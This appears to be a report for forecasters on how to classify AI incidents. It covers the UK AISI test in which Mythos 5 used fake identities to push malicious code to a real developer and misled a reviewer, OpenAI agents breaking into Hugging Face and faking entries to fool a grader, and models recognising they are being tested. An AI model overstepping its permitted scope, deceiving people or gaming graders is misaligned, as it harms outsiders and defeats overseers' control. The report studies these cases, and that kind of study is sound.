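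Even these questions can leave room for dispute. Manifold's *Will an AI system autonomously access restricted high-risk systems or data* requires a deployed AI system, "not just a lab demo", to act on its own initiative. The Hugging Face agents were in a test, and most ran on a model that OpenAI never meant to release. But the servers they broke into were real, and some of the agents ran on a model that the public was already using, though in a different configuration. The question also covers only systems and data whose misuse could cause serious harm. The agents downloaded private files belonging to another hacking test, and a resolver would have to decide whether those files met that standard.

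It isn't clear whether anyone has yet resolved a market or a Metaculus question because of the incident, or formally disputed a resolution over it. The Metaculus question about stolen weights mentions the incident, but its answer won't show whether the attack was misalignment or misuse.

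## The UK AI Security Institute's test and its replays

Some of OpenAI's agents wrote that they had no permission to attack Hugging Face. In another hacking test that month, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 attacked a real software developer and wrote that the developer was part of the exercise. If it believed this, the attack could have been an honest mistake. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which ran the test, later replayed the attack many times, varying the information given to the agent, to see whether the belief had affected its behavior.

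### The attack on a software project

AISI asked seven models to break into simulated networks and find a protected piece of data. It disclosed in August that agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Most were part of one long effort by a single agent.

AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. Like OpenAI in its own test, it had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. It had not told the agents to stay off the open internet or to avoid deceiving people.

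In the worst run, Mythos 5 first tried permitted methods and failed. It then concluded that a machine in the exercise was downloading software from a public project. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the project's developers had no link to the test. The model submitted malicious code to the project and used fake identities to press for its approval. When a reviewer pointed out problems, the model called them an "honest mistake" and tried to put the malicious code back in, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The maintainer refused the code, and the run ended only when the model had used up its budget. AISI has found no real-world harm.

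The lying doesn't show what the model believed, because an agent that thinks the people around it are characters in an exercise has no particular reason to be honest with them.

### How a replay tests an excuse

UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), published in October, defines alignment as whether a model "reliably acts as intended, including respecting the limits it has been given". Even an honest mistake about the limits could be an alignment failure under that definition, so a resolver has to look at the experiments, not just the title.

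AISI's replays, like the ones Anthropic had made of its own incidents, tested whether correcting a false belief would stop the attack. The number to look at is:

Effect = P(attack | told the target is real) − P(attack | not told)

The honest-mistake explanation predicts a large negative effect. An effect near zero means that the belief wasn't what the attack depended on.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, ran the experiment for AISI in four steps:

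1. They took the notes that Mythos 5 had when it was about to submit the malicious code. On long tasks, software regularly condenses an agent's work so far into notes like these, because a model can keep only so much text in view.
2. They edited the notes. They replaced misleading words such as "personas" with neutral ones, and then added up to 16 clarifications. One placed the maintainer outside the exercise's authorised targets, and another warned of real-world consequences.
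3. They let the model carry on from the edited notes for up to 50 turns. Another AI model made up the responses of whatever it tried to reach, so nothing touched the internet.
4. Separately, they gave the model the same notes and asked it directly whether the attack would harm a real person and whether it was within the scope of the exercise.

The researchers ran 225 replays per model, 25 at each of nine levels ranging from no clarifications to all 16. They counted a replay as an attack even if the model only prepared one. The design didn't vary each clarification separately, so it can't show which mattered most. That hardly matters for Mythos 5, whose attack rate did not change as clarifications were added. With all 16 in place, it attacked in all 25 replays. Luck is a poor explanation for that result, since a model with a true attack rate below 89% would produce it less than 5% of the time.

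The direct questions suggest that the model had not simply overlooked the new facts. With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 already answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, yet it attacked when it resumed the task from the same kind of notes.

A blunter edit worked much better. When Järviniemi and colleagues added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to its notes, Mythos 5 attacked in only 3 of 25 replays. The model could evidently understand its notes and act on them. It usually obeyed a flat prohibition, but being told it was about to harm a stranger made no difference, which is hard to explain as an honest mistake. However, the edited notes still listed the attack among the next steps, so the model may partly have been following a plan it took to be its own.

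Depending on the model, between 11% and 57% of the attacking replays contained any explicit reasoning about harm. In the rest, the model may have been able to recognise the harm if asked, but never thought about it while working. A question that counts an AI only if it "knowingly" overstepped should state whether being able to recognise the harm is enough.

Mythos 5's belief that the maintainer was simulated also seems to have followed the attack more than it caused it. In the 25 replays with every clarification, Järviniemi and colleagues asked Mythos 5 about the maintainer after each turn. The longer it had been attacking, the more often it answered that the maintainer was simulated. Another model, Claude Opus 5, judged whether anything Mythos 5 had seen in the meantime justified this shift. It found evidence pointing the other way in 18 replays, no evidence either way in six, and support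 in one.

Many of the model's reasons were poor. It took a file meant for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers use such assistants. It sometimes argued that the date, 2026, showed that the environment was artificial, although the date was correct. Every bad argument the researchers identified favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They call this "motivated reasoning", probably to finish the task. The one-sidedness is slightly weaker evidence of this than it seems, because the maintainer was real and bad arguments for a true conclusion are easier to miss. Still, Mythos 5 gave more of these arguments than less capable Claude models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them.

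### Anthropic's replays began earlier

Anthropic released its own assessment, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), on the same day. Constantin quotes its conclusion, "a serious failure of alignment". Anthropic also replayed the transcript, but from several points, including some before the attack started. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) gives the rates, which are in the table beside AISI's.

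| Replays of Mythos 5 | What the investigators changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, attack under way | Added all 16 clarifications | Attacked in 25 of 25 |
| AISI, attack under way | Added these and "DO NOT ATTACK" | Attacked in 3 of 25 |
| Anthropic, early points | Nothing | Began the attack in 83% |
| Anthropic, early points | Edited the model's earlier reasoning to note possible harm to real people | Began the attack in 13% |
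| Anthropic, middle or late in the attack | Nothing | Stopped by itself in 2% |
| Anthropic, middle or late in the attack | Showed that the developers were real | Stopped by itself in 5% |

AISI's replays began when the attack was well under way, so they should be compared with the Anthropic replays that started later in the attack. The results are similar. The information had no effect in AISI's replays and an effect of about three percentage points in Anthropic's. In the Anthropic replays that started early in the attack, however, the effect was 70 percentage points, which is roughly what the honest-mistake explanation predicts.

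The early edit was a different kind of change, though, because Anthropic put the thought of harm into the model's own reasoning instead of giving it evidence and letting it draw the conclusion. The result shows that Mythos 5 usually holds back once it has thought about the harm, but not why it failed to think of it. Anthropic suggests that "momentum" then kept the attack going. On this account, the model drifted into the attack carelessly and continued when it should have known better. Continuing would be enough for most question texts, since they don't require the first step of an attack to be the misaligned one.

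The two organisations differ most over newer models. In Anthropic's replays, Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and an internal model began the attack 0% to 13% of the time. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thinks better alignment training may have contributed to these low rates, while AISI can't rule out that the newer models behaved well because they recognised they were being tested.

AISI's doubts come partly from a separate experiment, in which Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, against 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and none for Opus 5.5. But the possibility that the exercise might be an alignment test appeared in Mythos 5's reasoning in only 2% of runs, and much more often in the reasoning of the newer Claude models. The disagreement affects forecasts, though not how to classify the July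 incident. If AISI's worry is right, the newer models' low rates are weak evidence of what they would do outside a test.

A resolver shouldn't treat the two reports as fully independent confirmation of each other. AISI and Anthropic worked from the same transcripts and discussed their findings during the investigation. AISI is giving METR the transcripts for a separate review.

### What a replay leaves open

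A replay can show whether a belief affected what an agent did, but not whether the agent held that belief. Suppose a hunter shoots a person he mistook for a deer, and it later turns out that he would have fired even if he had known it was a person. He was still mistaken when he fired. Similarly, Mythos 5 may have believed that the maintainer was simulated, even if it would have attacked a person it knew to be real. A question about what the AI "believed" or "intended" could therefore resolve differently from one about whether it disregarded the harm. The question's wording can avoid this by counting an agent that continues after receiving clear evidence that its target is real. To apply that wording to the July run, AISI would need to find such evidence in the run's transcript, because the clarifications existed only in the replays.

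The 225 replays also all start from one transcript, so they reveal a lot about one situation and little about others. Results vary a great deal with the set-up. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that a newer Anthropic assessment found severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulated runs of Mythos 5.1. The same model had a rate of 0.3% in AISI's exercises. The two studies presumably tested different situations and counted different things, but a resolver who saw only one would get a very misleading impression of the model.

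Replays may become less useful as models get better at spotting them. AISI left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of its main replay results because the model was too aware of the simulation. In the 100 exercises, the model wrote in 89% of runs that its tools' responses were fabricated. If a model like this caused a catastrophe in 2028, investigators could replay the event and still not know whether the model was reacting to the facts they had changed or to the replay itself.

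Outsiders also depend on the developer for access. AISI had the full transcripts, the models' unsummarised reasoning and permission to run the models without their usual filters, but it lacked the training information it would need to confirm its explanation. A developer can also keep a model away from AISI's tests, as the title of eWeek's article indicates. A question could accept a published replay study as evidence, but requiring one would be risky.

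### Whether AISI's carelessness explains the attack

AISI gave hacking agents without filters access to the open internet, and had no system designed to monitor them as they worked. It admits that it had accepted this risk with earlier models and did not revisit the decision quickly enough. Anthropic notes that AISI provided the internet access deliberately, whereas in Anthropic's own incidents the access resulted from a misconfiguration. This difference strengthens the case for negligence, because AISI knew that its agents could reach outsiders.

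The instructions encouraged the agents to keep trying different methods, and in some runs they mistakenly prohibited the intended solution. XenoSpectrum reports that Mythos 5 tried the prohibited solution in 7 of 10 runs with this mistake. Those attempts are hard to classify because the model violated its instructions but did what the designers had wanted. The attack on the maintainer is easier to classify because neither the instructions nor the designers called for it. Mythos 5's output sometimes included the argument that the maintainer wasn't on the list of prohibited targets, but no such list would name an unrelated developer.

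Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic judged the overreach somewhat less severe than in the case where Mythos 5 published a malicious package, partly because the faulty instructions made it so hard to succeed within the rules. Anthropic considered the dishonesty worse. AISI doesn't think the faulty instructions fully explain the behaviour, because agents also overstepped in some runs where they had what they needed to solve the exercise properly.

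AISI's choices about internet access and filters applied to all the models, so comparing them gives a rough test of the negligence explanation. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), while the other six models did so in 1 of 79 combined (about 1%). If the set-up alone had caused the behaviour, the rates should have been closer. Something about Mythos 5 clearly mattered, but the comparison isn't conclusive, because some of the other models may have been less capable of such an attack and the faulty instructions may not have been spread evenly.

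Negligence by AISI doesn't rule out misalignment, but Metaculus' malfunction question excludes cases of poor monitoring, so it would probably leave this incident out. A narrower exclusion would cover only harm that the operator's carelessness would have caused even if the agent had kept to its task. AISI's incident would then count, because an agent that downloaded its tools and otherwise stayed inside the exercise would have bothered nobody. A blackout would stay excluded if a grid company skipped its testing and its agent misread a sensor, because the agent kept to its task and the harm happened anyway.

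### Whether harm during a test should count

Suppose the grid company's agent switched off the safety monitor during a test on a simulated grid, and a forgotten connection let it reach the real one, killing the same 120 people. A question that excludes "tests" would leave out these deaths, though most forecasters would surely expect them to count. If the question included every test, however, it could resolve YES because a model attacked an imaginary developer in one of AISI's 100 exercises.

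METR's list of incidents excludes tests designed to elicit misaligned behaviour, which works well for the case of the imaginary developer. But this exclusion would probably also omit some events that affected real people. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events in October 2026 in which agents in another organisation's alignment evaluation probed Epoch's site and impersonated staff. The table applies four possible rules to these cases, ignoring any threshold for harm.

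| Rule about tests | AISI's July incident | AISI's 100 simulated exercises | Agents on Epoch's website |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude all tests | Not counted | Not counted | Not counted |
| Exclude tests without the usual safeguards | Not counted | Not counted | Depends on the set-up |
| Exclude tests designed to elicit misalignment | Counted | Not counted | Probably not counted |
| Count only effects on real outsiders | Counted | Not counted | Counted |

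The last rule seems best for a question about catastrophes, because a death matters just as much if the agent that caused it was being tested. The rule should also cover the tester's own staff and systems if they weren't part of the exercise. Excluding tests without safeguards would be reasonable if forecasters want to know how dangerous a public product is. But developers and governments routinely run models without safeguards, and AISI warns that agents in research settings may cause harm.

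The question text should define an unsanctioned action as one the operator didn't intend, even if no instruction prohibited it. Otherwise, a trader could argue that AISI had permitted everything it didn't prohibit. A rule about leaving a "designated environment" would be a poor substitute, because AISI had given its agents internet access and they never broke out of their sandbox. The text must also specify whether attempts count. The maintainer rejected the code, so any question that requires damage would resolve NO, however clear the evidence of misalignment.

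If a question broadly exempts agents that thought they were in a simulation, an agent that caused a real blackout could be left out of the count because it had written beforehand that the grid was probably fake. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. They cite an OpenAI figure that models showed awareness of being in a simulation in 0.76% of internal deployment traffic, even though that work was real.

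## How laws and incident databases sort AI harms by cause

Lawmakers have had to decide which AI incidents companies must report, and several research groups already sort published incidents by cause. If one of these schemes separated misalignment from misuse and error, question writers could cite it instead of inventing their own categories.

### California's critical safety incidents

California's SB 53 is a 2025 law on "frontier" models, the ones that take the most computing power to train. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the enacted text. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and any of four things counts as one:

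1. Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, results in death or bodily injury.
2. A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

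The third and fourth limbs come closest to misalignment. A single injury is enough for the third, and the fourth doesn't require any harm. But SB 53 never defines "loss of control". In its opening findings, the legislature attributes catastrophic risks to both "malicious uses and malfunctions" and gives hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as examples, so it probably thought of loss of control as a malfunction. Someone could therefore argue that a grid agent was out of control when it misread a sensor and nobody stopped it in time.

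The second limb covers a good deal of misuse. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must do at least one of these things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
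- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"
- evade the control of its developer or user

Help with weapons is nearly always misuse. The rule about unsupervised conduct has the same weakness as Eterevsky's planning test, because it covers a blackout that a person told an AI agent to cause, if nobody supervises the agent. Murder and theft require a guilty state of mind, so someone has to decide what the equivalent is for an AI.

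The words "developer or user" make jailbreaks hard to classify. On a broad reading, Claude evaded Anthropic's control in the 2025 espionage campaign. However, "evading" suggests that the model acts on its own initiative, and in that campaign it was the hackers who evaded Anthropic's control.

Nobody was hurt in the July 2026 incidents, so only the fourth limb could apply to them. OpenAI's agents faked transcript entries to fool a grader, in a test designed to measure hacking rather than to elicit deception. OpenAI could still argue that a grader isn't "monitoring", or that a few small fakes don't show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. AISI's incident probably falls outside the limb, because Mythos 5 mostly deceived outsiders rather than its developer.

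### New York and the European Union

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it will take effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The Act uses California's definition of a critical safety incident, so it sorts causes in the same way (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). An earlier version instead had a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion of damage (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, 2026). A question that refers to "a safety incident under the RAISE Act" should therefore specify the version.

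Under the final version, a fall in share prices doesn't count as property damage. A California State Assembly committee analysis describes the same rule for SB 53. So a chatbot error like the one that wiped out $100 billion of shareholder value wouldn't qualify in either state.

The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" by its result. As Sidhu and colleagues quote it, this is an "incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that directly or indirectly leads to one of the following:

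- death or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Every version of the grid blackout is a serious incident under this definition, because 120 people died. The reporting deadline also depends on the kind of harm rather than its cause: two days for irreversible disruption of infrastructure, ten for a death and 15 for anything else. A question that relies on this definition can be used to establish that an AI was involved in a serious incident, but not whether anyone told it to cause the harm.

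The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which developers can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the Act, does refer to causes. It lists four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Only the last is mainly about AI systems that people can no longer direct. But the list is meant for developers assessing risks, and a resolver would need a separate rule to classify an event that had already happened.

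### Reports that the public can't read

California's reporting form covers much of what a resolver would want to know, including a short description of the incident and the reasons it qualifies. But SB 53 exempts these reports from the state's public-records law, and the RAISE Act has a similar exemption. The EU deadlines are for notifying authorities, and those notifications may not become public. Resolvers can use these reports only if someone publishes the findings.

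Both states must produce yearly summaries, California from January 2027 and New York from January 2028. These will contain only anonymised and aggregated information, and neither law requires separate figures for each type of incident. A summary could report three critical safety incidents without showing whether any was a loss of control.

The duty to report also falls on the model's developer. In the blackout example, California's law would require the laboratory to report within 15 days of discovering the incident, and New York's within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened. The grid company, which has the most useful logs, would have no duty to report under either law.

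Developers can still publish their own accounts, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2026. SB 53 gives resolvers slightly more reason to trust these accounts, because it bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except statements made reasonably and in good faith.

### How the AI Incident Database records intent

Manifold's loss-of-control market lists public incident databases among its sources. The best known is the AI Incident Database, a non-profit collection built from news articles, court filings and similar documents. Atherton and McGregor (2026) explain in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* that it records "publicly documented allegations of harm or near harm" and that its editors don't independently judge every factual claim. An entry therefore proves only that someone made an allegation and that the editors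 thought it met their standards.

The guide gives editors three overlapping "lenses" for looking at an incident: misuse, failure and security. Failure means a system does something harmful "contrary to the intended task or reasonable expectations". Security covers attackers who exploit a weakness in an AI system or its permissions. It advises editors to leave their own view of anyone's intent out of most descriptions. An agent switching off a monitor and an agent misreading a sensor would both count as failures.

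Intent appears instead in sets of labels that outside groups contribute. Those groups are responsible for their own labels, according to the AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies*. An older set, the database's *CSETv0*, comes from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Two people independently classified each incident, and others then reviewed the results. The "probable level of intent" field labels 72 incidents as accidents, 24 as unclear and four as "deliberate or expected". An incident is an accident if the harm arose because the system acted unexpectedly, so this field also gives the disabled monitor and the misread sensor the same label.

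Another field in the same set separates them better. It records which factors within the AI system led to the incident, and one incident can have several:

- **Specification** (45 incidents): the system's behaviour did not match the true intentions of its designer or operator.
- **Robustness** (35): the system operated unsafely because of its environment or inputs.
- **Assurance** (16): people could not adequately monitor or control the system.
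- **Unknown or unclear** (22).

The bad sensor fits "robustness", and the disabled monitor fits "specification" and perhaps "assurance". But "specification" is broader than misalignment, since it could include the loan-scoring system with a learned bias.

CSET's later labels help with mixed cases. In the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1*, annotators record whether someone intentionally developed or deployed the AI to do the harm. If so, they also record whether the reported harm was the expected one. This would cover a case where an employee orders a ten-minute outage and the AI causes a regional blackout.

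### CSET's six mechanisms

CSET has since sorted incidents by how the harm came about. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) describes three intentional mechanisms and three unintentional ones.

| Mechanism | Intentional? | How the harm happens |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | Yes | A developer builds the system for a harmful purpose |
| AI misuse | Yes | A user does harm with it against the developer's intentions |
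| Attacks on AI systems | Yes | A cyberattack changes what the system does |
| AI failures | No | The system makes an error, malfunctions or produces biased output |
| Failures of human oversight | No | People and the system work together badly |
| Integration harm | No | The system works as intended but has harmful side effects where it is used |

Hoffmann classified a random sample of 200 incidents from the AI Incident Database. AI failures were the most common mechanism, with 89 incidents. Another 48 involved either misuse of an ordinary model or a model built to cause harm, but the public record didn't show which. The distinction matters little to a question about misalignment, because a person wanted the harm in both cases.

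A more serious problem is that Hoffmann assumes harm was unintentional unless there is evidence that someone intended it. This is reasonable for a study of how to prevent harm, but in a forecasting question that excludes misuse, an employee could order a blackout, delete the evidence, and have the resulting deaths count as unintentional.

Misalignment is not one of the six mechanisms, so an agent that disables a monitor would most naturally be classed as an AI failure, along with the misread sensor and a biased sentencing tool.

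The mechanism for human oversight is more helpful, because it covers the tired engineer who approves a dangerous plan without treating the engineer as the only cause. Hoffmann's example is a voice-recognition system that checked for cheating in an English test for immigrants to the UK and flagged 97% of the recordings as suspicious. Human reviewers still classified more than half of the flagged tests as invalid, and the government cancelled visas based on their list.

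### MIT's labels for who, why and when

The MIT AI Risk Repository catalogues risks that researchers have described. Its "causal taxonomy" gives each risk three labels, which the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* briefly defines. MIT's AI Incident Tracker applies the same labels to events in the AI Incident Database, whose *MIT* page gives the totals for 988 incidents.

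| Label | What it records | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | Whether an AI's or a human's decision or action caused the harm | AI 699, human 281, other 8 |
| Intent | Whether the harm was an expected outcome of pursuing a goal | Unintentional 560, intentional 416, other 12 |
| Timing | Whether it happened before or after deployment | After 958, before 22, other 8 |

These totals limit how many incidents can have a particular combination of labels, but they don't give the exact number. At most 428 incidents are intentional or "other", so at least 271 of the 699 that AI caused must be unintentional, and at most 560 can be.

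The combination "AI, unintentional" leaves out harm that people caused or intended, but it covers ordinary errors as well as misalignment. The grid company didn't want its agent to misread a sensor or to switch off a safety monitor, so both blackouts would probably get this label.

Some misalignment could also be classified as "AI, intentional", because the definition doesn't specify whose goal it means. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face expected to get in, and did so in pursuit of a goal. But MIT's own example of an intentional risk is an AI that someone programmed to deceive, which is closer to misuse. At least 127 incidents must be "AI, intentional", since there are 416 intentional incidents and only 289 that AI didn't cause. Those incidents don't necessarily involve AI systems with bad aims.

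MIT's finer labels, which sort incidents by type of risk, come closer to separating out misalignment. Subdomain 7.1 is "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values", and its definition mentions misaligned behaviour. Subdomain 7.3 is "lack of capability or robustness", which is mostly error. Domain 7 has 261 incidents, of which 253 are in 7.3, so at most eight are in 7.1. That is less than 1% of incidents across all domains. A question could require the 7.1 label, though MIT designed it to classify risks in general, not to settle what happened in one case.

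The mix of incidents has also changed as the database has grown. In a later version of the data that *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) uses, malicious actors account for 567 of 1,498 incidents (38%), up from 283 of 988 (29%). The share for AI safety, failures and limitations fell from 26% to 21%. These shifts may reflect changes in news coverage more than changes in AI. The database depends heavily on journalists, and MIT AI Risk Initiative finds that the most common purpose of the systems involved is making deepfake videos.

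### The blackout under SB 53 and MIT's labels

The table assumes that the agent runs on a frontier model and that the facts are public.

| The blackout | Category | SB 53 critical safety incident? | MIT entity and intent | MIT subdomain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An employee orders it and the agent obeys | Misuse | Yes, if nobody supervised the agent | Human, intentional | 4.2, cyberattacks and mass harm |
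| An outsider hides instructions in a weather bulletin | Misuse | Probably | Human, intentional | 4.2, or 2.2 for attacks on AI systems |
| The agent switches off a safety monitor | Misalignment | Yes | AI, probably unintentional | 7.1, AI pursuing its own goals |
| The agent misreads a sensor | Error | Probably not | AI, unintentional | 7.3, lack of capability |
| An employee orders a short cut and the agent locks out the engineers | Both | Yes | Unclear | 4.2 or 7.1 |

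SB 53 separates misalignment from error fairly well but mixes it with misuse. MIT's entity and intent labels roughly do the reverse, separating misalignment from misuse but mixing it with error. A question could combine them by requiring a critical safety incident under SB 53 that MIT attributes to AI, but the first condition would be hard to check because the California reports are secret.

The last row is hard for MIT to classify because its coders must choose one option for each label. The tracker's team has suggested scoring how relevant each option is instead, so that an incident could count as partly misuse and partly misalignment.

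### How well coders agree

A version of Claude assigns MIT's labels. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025), written by the labelling tool's creator, describes how the model reads the reports on each incident, summarises them, chooses the labels and writes a short justification. In response to a second request, the model rates how severe the harm was. Spot checks suggested that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's. If an incident involved Anthropic, some traders might also object to a Claude model deciding the cause.

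Two coders can agree often just by luck, especially if nearly every incident gets the same label. Cohen's kappa is a measure of agreement that corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two coders each read the same 100 incidents and call ten of them misalignment, but only four of the ten are the same. They also agree that 84 incidents are not misalignment, so their observed agreement is 88%. If they had picked at random at those rates, they would have agreed 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82% of the time. Kappa is therefore (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.33. Observed agreement is high mostly because of the 84 incidents that neither coder called misalignment. They agreed on only four of the 16 that at least one of them did.

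The best evidence on MIT's labels comes from a small pilot study, MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026). Two people with backgrounds in AI research each classified ten incidents. Their agreement, measured by a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.31 for severity ("fair" by the usual convention) and 0.56 for the level of risk under the EU's AI Act ("moderate"). The reviewers then settled on joint answers, which the study used to test eight language models.

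For the causal labels, the study measured agreement as the simple percentage of matches, and every model scored higher than the two people had scored with each other. But this percentage pooled entity, intent and timing, and timing is easy to match by chance. About 97% of the 988 incidents happened after deployment, so two coders who randomly labeled 97% of incidents as post-deployment would agree on timing about 94% of the time. The pooled score could therefore be high even if coders often disagreed about intent, the label that matters most for separating misuse from other harms.

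Other studies show how much agreement depends on the task. In *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), the author and an engineer at Meta independently assigned 20 incidents to the author's classes of AI failure and agreed on all of them (kappa = 1, with 21% agreement expected by chance). *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) measured agreement on whether incidents matched a given topic. For injuries involving autonomous vehicles, the average kappa was 0.56 between humans and 0.69 between a language model and a human. Neither task required judging whether an AI had pursued an unwanted aim, which is probably harder.

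Labels can also change without any change in the facts. The MIT team plans to reclassify the whole database with a new model and revised instructions. In its pilot, even the most consistent model, Claude Opus 4.6, gave the same answer only 94% of the time when it repeated the task. A question that depends on a database label should specify the field, the date on which the resolver will read it, and how the question resolves if the incident has no label by then.

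## When an expert panel or an inquiry decides the category

Question writers can name people to study the one incident their question depends on, instead of relying on database coders who work through hundreds. They have proposed expert panels, standing councils and official inquiries. If none of these delivers an answer, the platform has to find one itself.

### Panels of experts

Many of McCaslin and colleagues' questions rely on a panel. One of them, CX50, requires AI systems to cause more than a million deaths within a year, by 2050. A panel must then conclude that the deaths "were not the intention of a human or humans" with at least nominal control over the AI's relevant decisions. A panel must also find, within two years, that the world's response has done little to prevent a repeat. Forecasters rated this the most informative question in the study's comparison, at 6.3% of the maximum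 value of information.

CX50's panel decides only whether the people nominally in control of the AI wanted the deaths, so deaths caused by errors count as well as those caused by misalignment. Some misuse also counts. If an outsider hijacks an agent through a doctored weather bulletin, the resulting deaths count because the outsider has no nominal control over the agent and the people who do didn't want anyone to die.

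The text doesn't specify who picks the panel, which records it may see, or what happens if nobody convenes it. Since YES requires a finding from the panel, the question would presumably resolve NO without one. Another question, PV50, has the opposite default. Its first condition is that an AI causes at least 100 deaths or more than $1 billion of damage within a year, and that later analyses cannot attribute the incident "entirely to human error/malice". If nobody analyses the incident, it seems to meet that condition, so it could count under PV50 but not under the panel question.

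HS40's panel has an easier job because it can ignore what anyone intended. It has to decide whether a large company's damage would have happened without the AI systems the company used.

A few of the questions do specify who chooses the panel. MD30 depends on the judgement of Joe Carlsmith, a researcher who has written about power-seeking AI, or, if he is unavailable, of a panel nominated by people who were researchers at Open Philanthropy in 2022. For VL70, Open Philanthropy's 2022 leadership nominates the panel, but the question runs until 2070, and some of those people will probably have died by then. Open Philanthropy also funded the study, and McCaslin and colleagues describe the organisation as the largest funder of AI safety work on existential risk. Its nominees would know the subject well, but sceptics might expect them to find misalignment too readily.

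A question writer can avoid assembling a panel by naming an organisation that already does this kind of work. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, from the same institute, describes a question that depends on METR and is due to resolve by 2030. Forecasters can study the named organisation's track record, though organisations can change a lot in a few years, and METR has already changed its name once.

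### Resolution councils and the platform's fallback

*AI safety forecasting questions*, a long list that Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2023, relies on a "resolution council" for questions that would otherwise have no source for an answer. The council would be a group of people willing to make a subjective judgement after a good-faith effort. It would mostly estimate quantities, such as how much the Chinese government spends on training AI models.

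One weakness of the idea, according to the list, is that a council resolving a question about the risk of AI takeover "wouldn't necessarily have more information than other forecasters". A council deciding what caused a catastrophe would have the same problem. Unless the developer shares its records, the council will be reading the same news reports as everyone else.

A council also needs time. The organisers of an earlier one planned for at least five AI researchers to settle a batch of questions in about two hours, by majority vote and without having to give reasons. Two hours might be enough to decide whether two benchmarks are comparable, but nobody could read the transcripts of a serious incident in that time.

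If a named panel or council never reports, whoever normally resolves questions on the platform makes the decision. On Manifold that is usually the market's creator, and on Metaculus it is the staff. Some crypto-based prediction markets send disputes to a vote among holders of a particular token. Anyone who buys the token can vote, and voters may also have bet on the answer.

| Decider | Who picks them | What they see | If they never report |
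|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | Often unstated, sometimes a named organisation | Often unstated, so probably only what is public | NO or YES, depending on which side needs the finding |
| Resolution council | Whoever sets it up | Public information, unless a developer shares more | The platform decides |
| Inquiry | A government, or the developer under investigation | Records it can demand, or that the developer agrees to share | Depends on the question text |
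| Platform fallback | Creators and token voters choose themselves; the platform hires its staff | Public information | The platform can annul the question, closing it with no answer |

Panels, councils and platforms therefore all depend on inquiries conducted by others. The inquiries into the Hugging Face attack were unusually open, and they show what information these decision-makers can expect to receive and when.

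### When the facts about Hugging Face came out

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July 2026 without knowing who was behind it. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, recounts what happened next. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, one of OpenAI's monitoring tools flagged unusual activity. OpenAI found evidence against its own agents on 20 July and publicly took responsibility the next day.

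A resolver who had to classify the attack on 17 July would probably have blamed a criminal and called it misuse, but four days later that answer would have been wrong. Hugging Face had by then contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

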